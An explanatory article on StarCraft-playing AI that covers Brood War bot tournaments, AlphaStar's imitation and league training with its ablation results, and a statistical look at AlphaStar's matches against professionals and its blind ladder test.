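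Kim and colleagues ran a new tournament of 9,450 games among 15 bots dating from 2012 to 2015 and compared the results with the human players' ratings of each bot's performance. The correlation was 0.05, which is practically zero. Newer bots won 74% of their games against bots from earlier years, but the human ratings did not improve over time. They concluded that, from a human point of view, the bots had made little progress.

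That conclusion probably goes too far. The players rated how well a bot seemed to play, on a five-point scale, and a bot can become harder to beat without looking any cleverer. Bots from 2015 played a third of the games but accounted for 15 of the 33 human losses. They won about 17% of their games, compared with 10% for the older bots. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that the bots may have improved against people too.

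### Companies, hobbyists and the years since 2017

Facebook entered CherryPi in the 2017 AIIDE competition and came sixth, behind several bots by lone programmers. The result is poor evidence about machine learning in StarCraft, because CherryPi chose from a fixed list of strategies with the same UCB1 formula that UAlbertaBot had used five years earlier. CherryPi's designers had built it in modules so that they could later replace some with learned ones. Firstpost's *Facebook's first AI bot for 'StarCraft'* (2017) nevertheless presented the result as machine learning losing to hand-written rules.

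In 2018 a Samsung bot called SAIDA won a tournament for StarCraft programs. Its creators had programmed it by hand to choose a strategy based on what the opponent was doing. They were also working on a version that used reinforcement learning, but it wasn't ready in time, according to MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*. Facebook came second and a Chinese team third, and both of their bots used more machine learning than SAIDA. The Chinese team had built its bot in only six weeks by adapting existing code.

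PurpleWave, Stardust and BananaBrain, all of which play Protoss, have been among the leading bots since then. PurpleWave had already come second at AIIDE in 2017, and its design addressed some of the weaknesses that humans had exploited. Its network of strategies links openings to plans for the middle and end of the game. Before a battle, it simulates several tactics for both sides, such as charging in or running away, and suggests one to each squad. Units take the suggestion into account but act individually.

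These bots may be much stronger than the ones Song beat, but they may have improved mainly at beating other bots, as the 2018 study gives reason to suspect. Even the language models that now write Brood War bots compete only against other programs.

No leading bot seems to have played a well-documented match against a Brood War professional from 2018 to 2026. In December 2018, a fan claimed online that a bot had beaten the five-time ASL winner Kim Min-chul (Soulkey). The fan didn't name the bot or give a score, so it is impossible to tell whether this was a serious match or a casual game. The claim is worth checking because it is the only hint that a player of his standing has ever lost to a program.

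After the 2018 competition, Churchill said of the gap between bots and top professionals, "We aren't even close." He was well placed to judge, and nothing suggests he was wrong at the time, but nobody appears to have measured the gap since. No Brood War champion is known to have lost a serious match to a program, and whether one would lose today is unknown.

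## How AlphaStar was trained and which parts mattered

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, learned nearly everything it did, while most Brood War bots still relied on hand-written rules. It first copied human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself, and reached Grandmaster level in 2019. How much of its skill came from each stage matters because, if most of it came from copying, the same method would work only where people have already recorded a huge number of examples.

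The finished system, which Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature*, differs in several ways from the preliminary version that played professionals in December 2018.

### What the network receives and puts out

At each step, AlphaStar's neural network receives an overview map and a list of the units it can see, with their types, positions and other attributes, rather than pictures of the screen. The fog of war hides the same enemy units from it as from a human. For visible enemy units outside its camera view, the list gives only the owner, type and position.

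The network then builds each command one part at a time. It chooses a type of action from several hundred, then how long to wait before looking at the game again, then which of its units should act, and finally a target. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so if the action is an attack, the target will probably be an enemy. Choosing in steps means the network never has to compare all 10²⁶ possible commands at once.

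The network processes the list of units with a transformer, a component also used in language models, which compares each unit with every other. "Scatter connections" place each unit's description at its location on the map, so the network can combine unit and map information. A pointer network picks units from the list, which can be any length. An LSTM, a memory component, carries information from one step to the next, since an army that AlphaStar scouted a minute ago may now be hidden by the fog of war.

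AlphaStar has 139 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it needs only 55 million of them to play. Most of the rest help to estimate who is winning, which is useful only during training.

### Copying human players

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar by imitation learning on 971,000 recorded games by players with a ladder rating above 3,500, the top 22%. The network received the state of a game at some moment and predicted the player's next action. Training adjusted the weights so that the network assigned a higher probability to the action the player actually took.

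DeepMind trained one network for each race, then trained each further on a total of about 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this extra step raised the network's win rate from 87% to 96% against the "elite" bot, the strongest opponent built into StarCraft II that doesn't cheat.

Imitation alone gave AlphaStar an average ladder rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. That is impressive, given that Vinyals and colleagues had found in 2017 that standard reinforcement learning made no significant progress in the full game. But AlphaStar had copied players rated above 3,500, and its own rating was near the bottom of that range. Nearly three quarters of all players rated above 3,500 would still have ranked above it.

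The network also received a summary, called *z*, of the human player's strategy. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. Given different summaries, the same network would follow different human strategies. The researchers left the summary blank 10% of the time so that the network also learned to play without one, as it later did on the ladder.

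### Learning from wins

In the second stage, the programs played one another and received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because that reward comes only at the end of a game, AlphaStar also learned a value function, which estimates the final result from the current situation. Roughly, if an action leads to a better result than the value function predicted, training makes that action more likely.

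During training, the value function received information from both players, including what the fog of war would normally hide. The part of the network that chose actions never received the opponent's information.

Suppose a program scouts well and builds the right army, but then loses it in a careless attack. If training used only the final result, a loss would discourage the good decisions along with the bad one. The researchers therefore added an "upgoing policy update", which follows the game forward only while the program's actions are at least as good as expected. When it reaches the careless attack, it uses the value function's estimate in place of what happened afterwards, so the earlier decisions can still get credit.

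Human games also influenced this second stage of training. A program received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The main agents (the all-round players) also received extra rewards for following the *z* summary of a randomly chosen human game. For the build order, this reward depended on the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the program's list into the human's. Each kind of extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, so the programs had some freedom to depart from the human plan.

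The researchers wanted to keep the programs from giving up on strategies that take longer to learn, such as using aircraft. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that neglected strategies look worse and worse because the program no longer practises them.

### A worked example of self-play

AlphaStar's training had to deal with the cycle of rushing, defending and expanding early. Suppose each plan wins 90% of the time against the plan it counters, and two players with the same plan each win half their games. In plain self-play, each switch to the next plan then raises the program's win rate against its previous version from 50% to 90%, which looks like progress even though the program is only going round the cycle.

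One older remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the program trains against all its past versions equally often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the resulting mix of strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, a mix that no opponent can exploit. DeepMind found that this didn't produce strong StarCraft II programs. The program wastes many of its games on old versions it already beats almost every time.

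AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses more often the opponents that the program loses to. If x is the program's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent gets a weight of

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where p is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. The probability of choosing an opponent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

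Suppose a program that always rushes has ten past versions to train against. Eight of them expand early, one rushes and one defends. With p = 2, each expander has a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, the rusher has 0.25 and the defender has 0.81. The weights add up to 1.14.

| Past versions | Chance of beating each | Share of games, equal choice | Share of games, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that expand early | 90% | 80% | 7% |
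| 1 that rushes | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| 1 that defends | 10% | 10% | 71% |

When training opponents are chosen with equal probability, the program wins 78% of its games by rushing and would win only 50% by expanding, so training does not correct its weakness against defenders. Prioritised choice matches it with defenders more often. Rushing then wins only 24% of games and expanding wins 70%, so training strongly favours learning a new strategy.

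If the program switched to expanding every time, it would lose to rushes, and the weights would shift again. In rock, paper, scissors, the best it could do is mix the three options equally. In StarCraft it can do better because it can scout, recognise the opponent's plan and counter it. The changing weights keep giving it practice against whatever it handles worst.

A program may also learn little from an opponent that always beats it, so AlphaStar's training sometimes weighted opponents by x(1 − x), where x is the program's probability of winning. This weight is largest when the two sides are evenly matched.

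### The league

DeepMind called its whole collection of current and past programs the league. Twelve programs were in training at any time, four for each race:

- **One main agent**, which tried to beat everyone. It played 35% of its games by self-play and 50% against past players chosen by the prioritised rule. The other 15% were against past players it had forgotten how to beat and past main exploiters.
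- **One main exploiter**, which trained only against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- **Two league exploiters**, which looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The system regularly saved frozen copies of all these programs as new opponents. Once a main exploiter was beating all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or had run out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network. It reset league exploiters about a quarter of the times it saved them, and never reset main agents.

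DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise. The friend may repeat one awkward strategy until the player can deal with it, even though that strategy would lose to most other opponents.

Training took 44 days. Each of the 12 programs used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, for a total of 384. Each program also played 16,000 games of StarCraft II at once, or 192,000 across the league.

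### What the ablations found

Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed by training versions of AlphaStar with some components missing (ablations). They rated most of these versions on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0. The printed formula uses e instead of the usual 10, so a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of games, compared with 91% on the ordinary scale.

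| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| *Built-in "very easy" bot, for comparison* | 418 |
| *Built-in "elite" bot, for comparison* | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |
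| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters as well | 1,824 |

Without human data, the program played worse than the very easy bot. Perhaps more surprisingly, reinforcement learning that merely started from human play gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding a penalty for straying from human play gained another 380 points, and adding the build orders gained 140 more. Human games therefore mattered well beyond the start of training, since reinforcement learning made large gains only when something kept the program close to human play.

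The sizes of these steps depend partly on their order. The researchers added the build orders after the penalty, and both encourage variety, so the build orders might have added more than 140 points if they had come first.

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points. By the researchers' formula, the version with both would beat the version with neither about 67% of the time. The exploiters had a larger effect on relative population performance, which compares whole leagues, each using its best mix of players. That score rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds. A league with exploiters is apparently much harder to exploit, even if its main agents are only moderately stronger.

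A similar pattern appeared when the researchers changed the way programs chose their opponents:

| Choice of opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal choice among past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised choice | 1,273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half prioritised, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

The ratings understate how much the elaborate choice of opponents mattered. Plain self-play was only 21 points behind the best method, but programs trained that way forgot how to beat some earlier strategies. On average over training, they had at least one past version that they beat only 46% of the time. An opponent who could find the forgotten strategy would have a good chance against them.

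The network's design made a large difference to imitation. A basic version never beat the elite bot. Adding the choice of when to act next raised its win rate to 7%. Adding the pointer network then raised it to 36%, the transformer to 71% and the scatter connections to 87%.

Giving the value function both players' observations had the largest effect of any single change. In a separate test against fixed opponents, a program trained this way won 82% of its games, compared with 22% when the value function received only the program's own observations. In the same test, the upgoing update raised the win rate from 73% to 82%.

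### How far these results go

The ablations are good evidence that AlphaStar's methods needed human data at the scale DeepMind tested, but not that StarCraft requires human data in general. Each reinforcement learning experiment was limited to 10 billion steps, which the full system could process in a little over two days. A program without human data might have done much better after 44 days of training, or with a different method. DeepMind believed there was almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge, but no published experiment tested this at full scale. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go without human games.

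The experiments also covered only games between two Protoss players on one map, and AlphaStar's developers ran them. The ratings came only from games against AlphaStar's own programs, whose training had started from human games. A few of these programs had been trained separately on particular human strategies, such as an early attack with aircraft. A component that helps against these opponents might help less against a professional with a new strategy.

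The ladder ratings are less detailed but come from the full system. After imitation, league training raised each race's rating by more than 2,000 points, so AlphaStar became far better than the human play it had copied.

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested how well a program could play if it learned only from recorded games, not from games of its own. Several of them had worked on AlphaStar, so this isn't an independent check. They trained programs on the players' actions and the results from about 1.4 million games. The best programs beat a version of AlphaStar's original imitation network at least 90% of the time.

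The best new program still scored far below the finished AlphaStar, with 1,578 points against 2,968 on a scale where the built-in bot scores 1,000. AlphaStar's own fine-tuned imitation networks, which played one race each, scored 1,545. Mathieu and colleagues note that the final version used several orders of magnitude more computing power, and the systems aren't directly comparable in other ways. Even so, a gap of nearly 1,400 points is hard to explain unless playing new games contributed something that the recordings couldn't.

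Human data and self-play seem to have complemented each other. Imitation gave AlphaStar a range of workable strategies that reinforcement learning would have struggled to find, and league training then made it much better at carrying them out and responding to opponents. The credit can't be divided into percentages, because reinforcement learning without the human data produced almost nothing.

### How much human data, and what kind

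AlphaStar probably didn't need all of its 971,000 games just to play competently. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) at the Beijing company inspir.ai trained Terran programs on sets of 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games. With the same training settings, all three programs peaked at beating the elite bot slightly more than 70% of the time. More data helped only when the researchers also processed more examples in each training step. Mathieu and colleagues likewise found that a tenth of their data was nearly as good as all of it.

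But beating the built-in bot is a limited test, because a program can do it with one sound strategy. DeepMind wanted imitation to provide many strategies for the next stage of training, and these experiments don't show how many games that variety requires.

The quality of the games also matters. When Wang and colleagues used games by players rated above 5,300 in place of a similar number by players rated above 4,300, the peak win rate rose by about ten percentage points to 85%. Mathieu and colleagues kept only players rated above 6,000, which cut their data by about 98%, and the win rate fell from 84% to 65%. Both teams got their best results with the same approach used for AlphaStar, training first on all the games and then on a small set of excellent ones.

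Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who built a Zerg program at Tencent, found in *TStarBot-X* that how often the network sees each kind of action also matters. Players wait or give routine right-click orders very often, while some important decisions come up only once in a game. When the researchers showed the network fewer of the routine actions and more of the rare ones, its win rate against the elite bot rose from 68% to 85%.

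AlphaStar's LSTM memory may have made imitation worse. In tests by Mathieu and colleagues, the network won 70% of its games against the built-in bot with the LSTM and 84% without any memory. This is odd because StarCraft players have to remember what they scouted. Perhaps the bot is predictable enough that remembering doesn't help much. With a transformer memory, the network won 89%, but only after twice as much training.

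Look-ahead search, which AlphaStar had avoided, also produced a useful result. An imitation program's rating rose from 1,425 to 1,578 when it was given a learned model of the game and could search a small number of plausible actions while it played. But when search was used during training too, the program soon settled on a few actions whose value it overestimated. Search can apparently help in StarCraft II if a network first narrows the options, although it still relies on an imperfect model.

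### Training a league with less computing power

Han and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league didn't develop much variety either. At their training speed, each round would have taken more than ten days to give the exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar's had. With shorter rounds, an exploiter newly reset to the imitation network couldn't catch up with the main agent.

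They made three changes. Some exploiters began from networks specialised in a particular human strategy, and could build on earlier successes instead of starting over. The main agent learned a few hand-written rules, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. It was also penalised, during the first four minutes of each game, for playing too differently from its version of about 12 hours earlier. In week-long comparisons, the rules helped slightly and the penalty helped a great deal.

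They think the last change was necessary because their imitation network was weak. It sometimes lost to Platinum league players, while AlphaStar's had reached Diamond, one league higher. Keeping a program close to an imitation of human play is less useful if the imitation is poor.

Wang and colleagues had more success with the original design, despite using even less computing power per program. They kept AlphaStar's three kinds of agent, trained several main agents for variety, and used no hand-written rules.

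| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | All three | Zerg | Terran |
| Recorded human games | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Network weights | 139 million | 20 million | 49 million |
| Simultaneous games for each main agent | 16,000 | 2,240 | 1,000 |
| Steps processed per second for each main agent | 50,000 | 6,720 | 800 |

Each SCC program went through about 30 years' worth of StarCraft, compared with 200 years for AlphaStar. SCC and TStarBot-X, both smaller systems, beat Grandmaster players in test matches, so playing one race at that level takes far less hardware than AlphaStar used. TStarBot-X still used 144 graphics processors for 57 days, which most university groups can't afford. The two teams disagree about whether a smaller league needs new methods. Their systems differ in race, network and training data, so it is hard to tell what made the difference.

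Later researchers have also questioned how well AlphaStar used its exploiters. The main exploiters grew weaker during training, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents had become robust. Han and colleagues studied the same league and concluded that the exploiters could rarely keep up, so their computing power would have been better used elsewhere. Both may be right, and an exploiter's failure to win doesn't show whether the main agent has no weaknesses or the exploiter is too weak to find them.

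There is some evidence that AlphaStar used a narrower range of strategies than the size of its league suggests. Han and colleagues examined its recorded games against human Zerg players and found that its Zerg agent used only four types of unit: roaches, zerglings, ravagers and queens. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes ROA-Star, a later system meant to address this problem. It gives each exploiter a specific goal, which the paper reports makes exploiters much better at spotting weaknesses. It also trains the programs to model what the opponent is doing, so that they respond better during a game.

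### Which parts are specific to StarCraft

Vinyals and colleagues argue that most of AlphaStar's methods would work elsewhere. The network can handle any problem that involves images, lists and sets, and the league could suit any game with more than one player. They acknowledge that imitation needs many human demonstrations, and that they used their knowledge of StarCraft to decide that *z* should describe build orders and units. In another field, someone would have to work out the equivalent of a build order.

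The league has at least attracted interest outside DeepMind. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) builds on it because of its record in complex video games. The paper also describes a different method, used to train DeepNash for the board game Stratego. This method adjusts the learning rule to look for a Nash equilibrium directly, without a league of exploiters.

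## StarCraft II: matches against professionals and the blind ladder test

At Blizzard's BlizzCon convention in November 2018, someone asked Oriol Vinyals whether people could play against DeepMind's StarCraft II program that day. He answered, "For us, it's still a bit early in the research" (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). Less than six weeks later, the program, AlphaStar, beat a professional five games to none.

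Other researchers were a long way behind. *TStarBots*, a Tencent paper from September 2018, described programs for the full game as still far from professional level. The Tencent researchers believed they were the first to publish work on programs that could beat StarCraft II's built-in opponent.

AlphaStar is known to have played 11 games against two professionals, 360 games on the public ladder, and a casual series against Joona Sotala (Serral), the 2018 world champion.

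### The games against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar's first professional opponent was Dario Wünsch, a German player known as TLO. He normally plays Zerg, but AlphaStar could then only play Protoss against Protoss, so he had to play Protoss. AlphaStar won 5–0 on 12 December 2018. After another week of training, it beat TLO's teammate Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish Protoss specialist known as MaNa, 5–0 on 19 December. All ten games used version 4.6.2 of StarCraft II and a single ladder map, Catalyst LE.

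DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa played one live game against a new version of AlphaStar and won. This version had to move a camera around the map, as a human does, and had trained for only seven days, half as long as the programs MaNa had faced in December. It built many Stalkers, a mobile Protoss unit. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), MaNa scouted carefully and beat the Stalkers with an army of Immortals, which are slower but much tougher.

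Accounts of the score against MaNa differ. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind’s AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder* reports that he lost the first four games of a five-game match and won the last. DeepMind reports that AlphaStar beat him 5–0 in December and lost a separate game in January. The 11 replays DeepMind released are consistent with its account.

Many people added the games together and called the result 10–1. A commenter on the forum thread with that title objected that one version of AlphaStar had won ten games and a different version had lost one. It is hard to tell from a single game how much the change of version mattered. If it made no difference and AlphaStar was going to lose exactly one of the 11 games, there was a 1 in 11 chance that the loss would be the live game.

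Korzekwa suggests three possible reasons for the loss: the program struggled with the camera, it needed more training, or AlphaStar had always had obvious weaknesses that MaNa found only in his sixth game. Korzekwa thinks the first two are more likely. The third would matter most for interpreting the December results, because it would mean that MaNa lost those games partly for lack of practice.

### How good the two players were

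DeepMind introduced MaNa as one of the strongest StarCraft II players in the world and among the ten strongest Protoss players. Even if he was in the Protoss top ten, he could have ranked around thirtieth overall, because the game has three races. *Serral wins HomeStory Cup XX* (2019) lists him among several players who did not come close to qualifying for the 2019 world finals.

Neither MaNa nor TLO was world champion. Blizzard's *StarCraft II Celebrates a New Champion* (2018) reported that Serral had won the title at BlizzCon in November 2018, becoming the first player from outside South Korea to win a global final. DeepMind claimed only that AlphaStar was the first AI to defeat "a top professional player", which is a reasonable description of MaNa.

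AlphaStar's match against TLO is better evidence that it could beat a Grandmaster than that it could beat a professional. DeepMind called TLO a top professional with Zerg but only a Grandmaster-level player with Protoss. In the match he had to play Protoss, his second-best race, against a program that had trained only on Protoss.

### What five wins in a row can establish

An evenly matched player would win five games in a row about 3% of the time, so AlphaStar was probably better than MaNa under the conditions of their match, but the size of its advantage is much harder to estimate.

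Suppose AlphaStar had the same chance *p* of winning each game, and that the games were independent, meaning that the result of one had no effect on the others. The chance of five straight wins is then *p*⁵. A standard 95% confidence interval leaves out values of *p* so low that a result this good would happen less than 2.5% of the time. The lower bound is therefore the solution to

p⁵ = 0.025

which is about 0.48. In other words, a 5–0 score is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 48% to 100%. For ten wins out of ten, the lower bound is the solution to *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, or about 69%.

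The ten games don't share a single win rate, because TLO was not playing his own race and AlphaStar trained for another week before it played MaNa. The 69% figure depends on treating both matches as one experiment. The 48% figure from MaNa's match is more useful for judging whether AlphaStar was better than a professional playing his own race.

Even the 48% lower bound assumes that the games were independent, which there are good reasons to doubt. MaNa may have lost mainly because AlphaStar's style was strange to him. That would have affected all five games, so the later losses would add little information. If one cause decided the whole match, five wins are no stronger evidence than one, which gives a lower bound of 2.5%.

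### A new opponent every game

The players also faced a different program in each game, for a total of 11 by Korzekwa's count. DeepMind selected the programs from the mixture of strategies that proved hardest to exploit in its league training.

DeepMind switched programs during the match, which took away one of a professional's main advantages in a long match. After his first loss, TLO adjusted his strategy to counter the moves the winning program had favoured. According to IEEE Spectrum, the switch to another program made what he had learned useless.

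No program played more than one game, so the confidence bounds describe the average strength of a group of programs against someone meeting each of them for the first time. Even if every program had a weakness that a professional could find in two games, the match would still have ended 5–0.

In DeepMind's defence, human professionals also change strategies between games, partly so that their opponents can't prepare. DeepMind treated the whole mixture of programs as one player, and a player with ten good plans is harder to beat than a player with one. However, a human who changes plans still has the same habits and blind spots, which an opponent can learn. The programs had some things in common because they came from the same league, but TLO and MaNa each had only five games to discover them.

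The preparation was also one-sided. AlphaStar's training had started with a large collection of human games, while the two professionals had never seen AlphaStar play. After the match, MaNa said he had realised how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. With more practice against AlphaStar, he might have learned which mistakes it tended to make.

### The blind ladder test

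On 10 July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced a second test, in which AlphaStar would play on the European ladder under anonymous accounts against players who agreed to take part. Most players agreed, knowing they might meet AlphaStar but not when. AlphaStar received no information about who they were.

By this time, AlphaStar could play all three races, with tighter limits on its speed and on what it could see. The ladder's normal matchmaking system chose its opponents and maps. AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps then in use because Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not want to retrain it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that human players can also limit themselves to four maps.

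DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training.

| Version | Games with each race | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games only | 30 | Top 16% |
| After 27 days of league training | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days of league training | 30 | Top 0.15% on average |

Some players identified AlphaStar's accounts after 50 games in the second stage of the blind test. They noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. In replays, they also saw the accounts do things that would be extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind then ended the stage while AlphaStar's ratings were still rising. For the final stage, it spread the games over several accounts to make them harder to spot.

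The final version won 61 of its 90 games.

| Race | Wins in 30 games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

Terran and Zerg won the same number of games, but the Terran program earned a rating 213 points higher because it faced stronger opponents.

All three ratings were in the Grandmaster range and above those of 99.8% of ranked players. That percentage can make AlphaStar seem closer to the top than it was. About 90,000 people had played enough recent games on the European server to have a rank, and most were amateurs. The top 0.15% contains 135 people, so well over a hundred players in Europe alone were probably rated as high as AlphaStar or higher. The European ratings also give little indication of how AlphaStar compared with players who compete only in other regions, such as South Korea, whose players had won every global final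 before 2018.

Percentiles also become less informative near the top. If AlphaStar had improved enough to beat everyone on the server, its rating might have risen by hundreds of points, but the share of players ranked below it would have risen only from 99.8% to 100%.

### How DeepMind calculated the ratings

With the final games spread over several accounts, DeepMind could no longer rely on the rating that the ladder updates after each game. It used the formula behind the ladder's ratings instead, which Blizzard provided. For two players whose ratings are well established, the chance that the first player wins is approximately

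P(win) = Φ((r − s) / 568)

where *r* is the first player's rating and *s* is the opponent's. The symbol Φ stands for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A player with a lead of 100 points should win 57% of games, and one with a lead of 568 points should win 84%. Ratings on the StarCraft II ladder are more spread out than ordinary Elo ratings, so a 400-point lead means winning only 76% of the time.

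The researchers estimated AlphaStar's rating by finding the rating that made its actual results most likely. Suppose a program beats a player rated 5,800 and loses to one rated 6,200. If the program's rating is 6,000, it has a 64% chance of winning the first game and a 64% chance of losing the second, so the chance of both results is about 41%. At 6,300, it would be more likely to win the first game but less likely to lose the second, and the chance of both results falls to 35%. That chance is highest at 6,000, so 6,000 is the best estimate from these two games.

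The researchers checked the method on TLO's 200 most recent ladder games. It gave him a rating of 6,334, and his actual ladder rating was 6,336.

That check shows that the formula works well with 200 games, but AlphaStar played only 30 with each race. The Terran program won 18 of its 30, which is compatible with a true win rate from 41% to 77%. If all its opponents had been equally strong, its true rating could have been from about 5,770 to 6,330. Any rating in that range is very high, but the range is wide enough that the ranking of the three races could be partly luck. The samples for particular pairs of races were even smaller. For example, AlphaStar won every game it played as Protoss against Terran, but Vinyals and colleagues warn that there were few such games.

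### How far AlphaStar was from the best humans

TLO was rated 6,336, slightly above AlphaStar's best race, ten months after he had lost 5–0 to AlphaStar with his second-best race. The formula can also estimate how AlphaStar would do against stronger players. Vinyals and colleagues don't give a rating for the best human, so every row of the table below except the first uses an assumed rating.

| Opponent's rating | AlphaStar as Protoss | AlphaStar as Terran | AlphaStar as Zerg |
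|---|---|---|---|
| 6,336 (TLO) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 6,600 | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| 6,800 | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 7,000 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

If the best human had a rating of 7,000, AlphaStar would win one game in ten with its strongest race. Its chance of winning a best-of-five match would be less than 1%.

These estimates assume that the formula still holds for large differences in rating. Vinyals and colleagues found that it closely matched the results of both AlphaStar and human players rated above 6,000. The estimates also assume that AlphaStar's ratings are accurate, and would change a good deal if those ratings were off by 200 or 300 points. With a rating of 6,575, for instance, AlphaStar would still win only about 23% of its games against a 7,000-rated player.

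In January, DeepMind had estimated that even the camera version of AlphaStar was rated above 7,000. That version lost its only public game, and the final AlphaStar, after much longer training, reached 6,275 at best. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, because the two systems had different restrictions and the later one had to handle all three races. But the ladder ratings are the better guide to how a program does against people, because they came from games against the public, while the estimate of 7,000 came from DeepMind's internal leaderboard.

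Experts drew different conclusions from the ladder results. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he hadn't expected AI to become "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft so soon. David Churchill, who ran the Brood War competitions, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

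The ratings support Churchill. AlphaStar was superhuman only in the sense that it could beat nearly all humans, which every professional can also do. Scientific American reported that it had been unable to beat the world's best player, although programs had done so in chess and Go. DeepMind nevertheless considered its StarCraft II challenge complete.

### The games against Serral

The ladder results came out on 30 October 2019, just before that year's BlizzCon. *Take That, Humans!* reports that visitors to the convention stood in line to play against AlphaStar. Serral also played against it there and seems to have lost.

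There is second-hand evidence that AlphaStar beat Serral 4–1. In a forum thread about AlphaStar (franzji, 2019), a user called sneakyfox reported the score and said both sides had played Zerg. He linked to two tweets by TLO, who had been advising DeepMind and would have been in a good position to know. Another user replied that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys. A third questioned whether both sides had played Zerg, because the game he had seen involved Protoss. The score is probably right, but it is less certain that both sides played Zerg.

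The equipment could have made a big difference. Professionals practise for years with a particular mouse, keyboard and set of hotkeys, the keys they use to select groups of units and give orders. Without his usual setup, Serral would have had to think about actions he normally performs automatically, in a game where a few seconds can decide a battle. AlphaStar was unaffected because it sends its commands directly to the game.

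It is also unclear whether Serral was still world champion when he played AlphaStar. Upcomer's *StarCraft II WCS Global Quarterfinals* described him as the reigning champion during the event, with a record of 39 wins and 4 losses in Zerg-versus-Zerg matches. But Park Ryung-woo of South Korea, known as Dark, won the 2019 title at the same convention, and Serral may have played AlphaStar shortly before or after that.

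The 4–1 score is very hard to reconcile with AlphaStar's ladder rating. If we again assume that the best human had a rating of 7,000, and that this was Serral, AlphaStar would have had a 2% chance of winning each game as Zerg. Its chance of winning at least four out of five games would have been about one in a million as Zerg and about one in 2,000 as Protoss.

So AlphaStar was much stronger than its ladder rating, Serral was playing well below his usual level, or both. DeepMind may have brought an improved version to BlizzCon, and Serral had little chance to get used to it. No title or prize was at stake in the games, so he may have treated them as entertainment. The unfamiliar equipment and casual setting seem the simplest explanation, but nobody has tested it with a rematch on his own equipment.

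Even without these problems, winning four games out of five is compatible with a true win rate as low as 28%. The series is the closest thing in AlphaStar's record to a victory over a StarCraft II world champion. It shows that AlphaStar could win games against one of the best players in the world when he was badly equipped, but it is poor evidence that AlphaStar was the better player.

### Claims for later programs

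Besides the wins that SCC and TStarBot-X had over Grandmaster players, Wang and colleagues reported that SCC beat top professionals at a live event.

The developers arranged these matches and reported the results themselves, so they could choose which players to invite, which version of the program to use and which results to publicise. DeepMind had much less control over the ladder test, since Blizzard's system chose the opponents and the published paper included the number of games. However, beating Grandmasters is a lower standard than beating MaNa.

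The same caution applies to DI-star, an open-source StarCraft II program, and to ROA-Star.

### Named champions or anonymous opponents

A match against a famous player is easy to understand, and the player has a strong reason to try hard. Because he knows he is facing a machine, he can also look for weaknesses that only a machine would have. But a short match against one person provides little data, and the result may depend heavily on his style or mood that day.

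A blind ladder test has nearly the opposite strengths to a match against a professional. AlphaStar met many opponents with different styles, who mostly played as they would against a human, and its rating can be compared directly with those of thousands of people. However, few of these opponents were near the very top, and one who found a weakness usually had no chance to use it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

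A serious weakness can have little effect on a ladder rating. A program might win 70% of its games against opponents of a certain strength but always lose to one unusual strategy. If one opponent in 20 uses that strategy, the program's overall win rate falls to 66.5%. By Blizzard's formula, that lowers its rating by only about 55 points, even though a professional who knew about the weakness could beat it every time.

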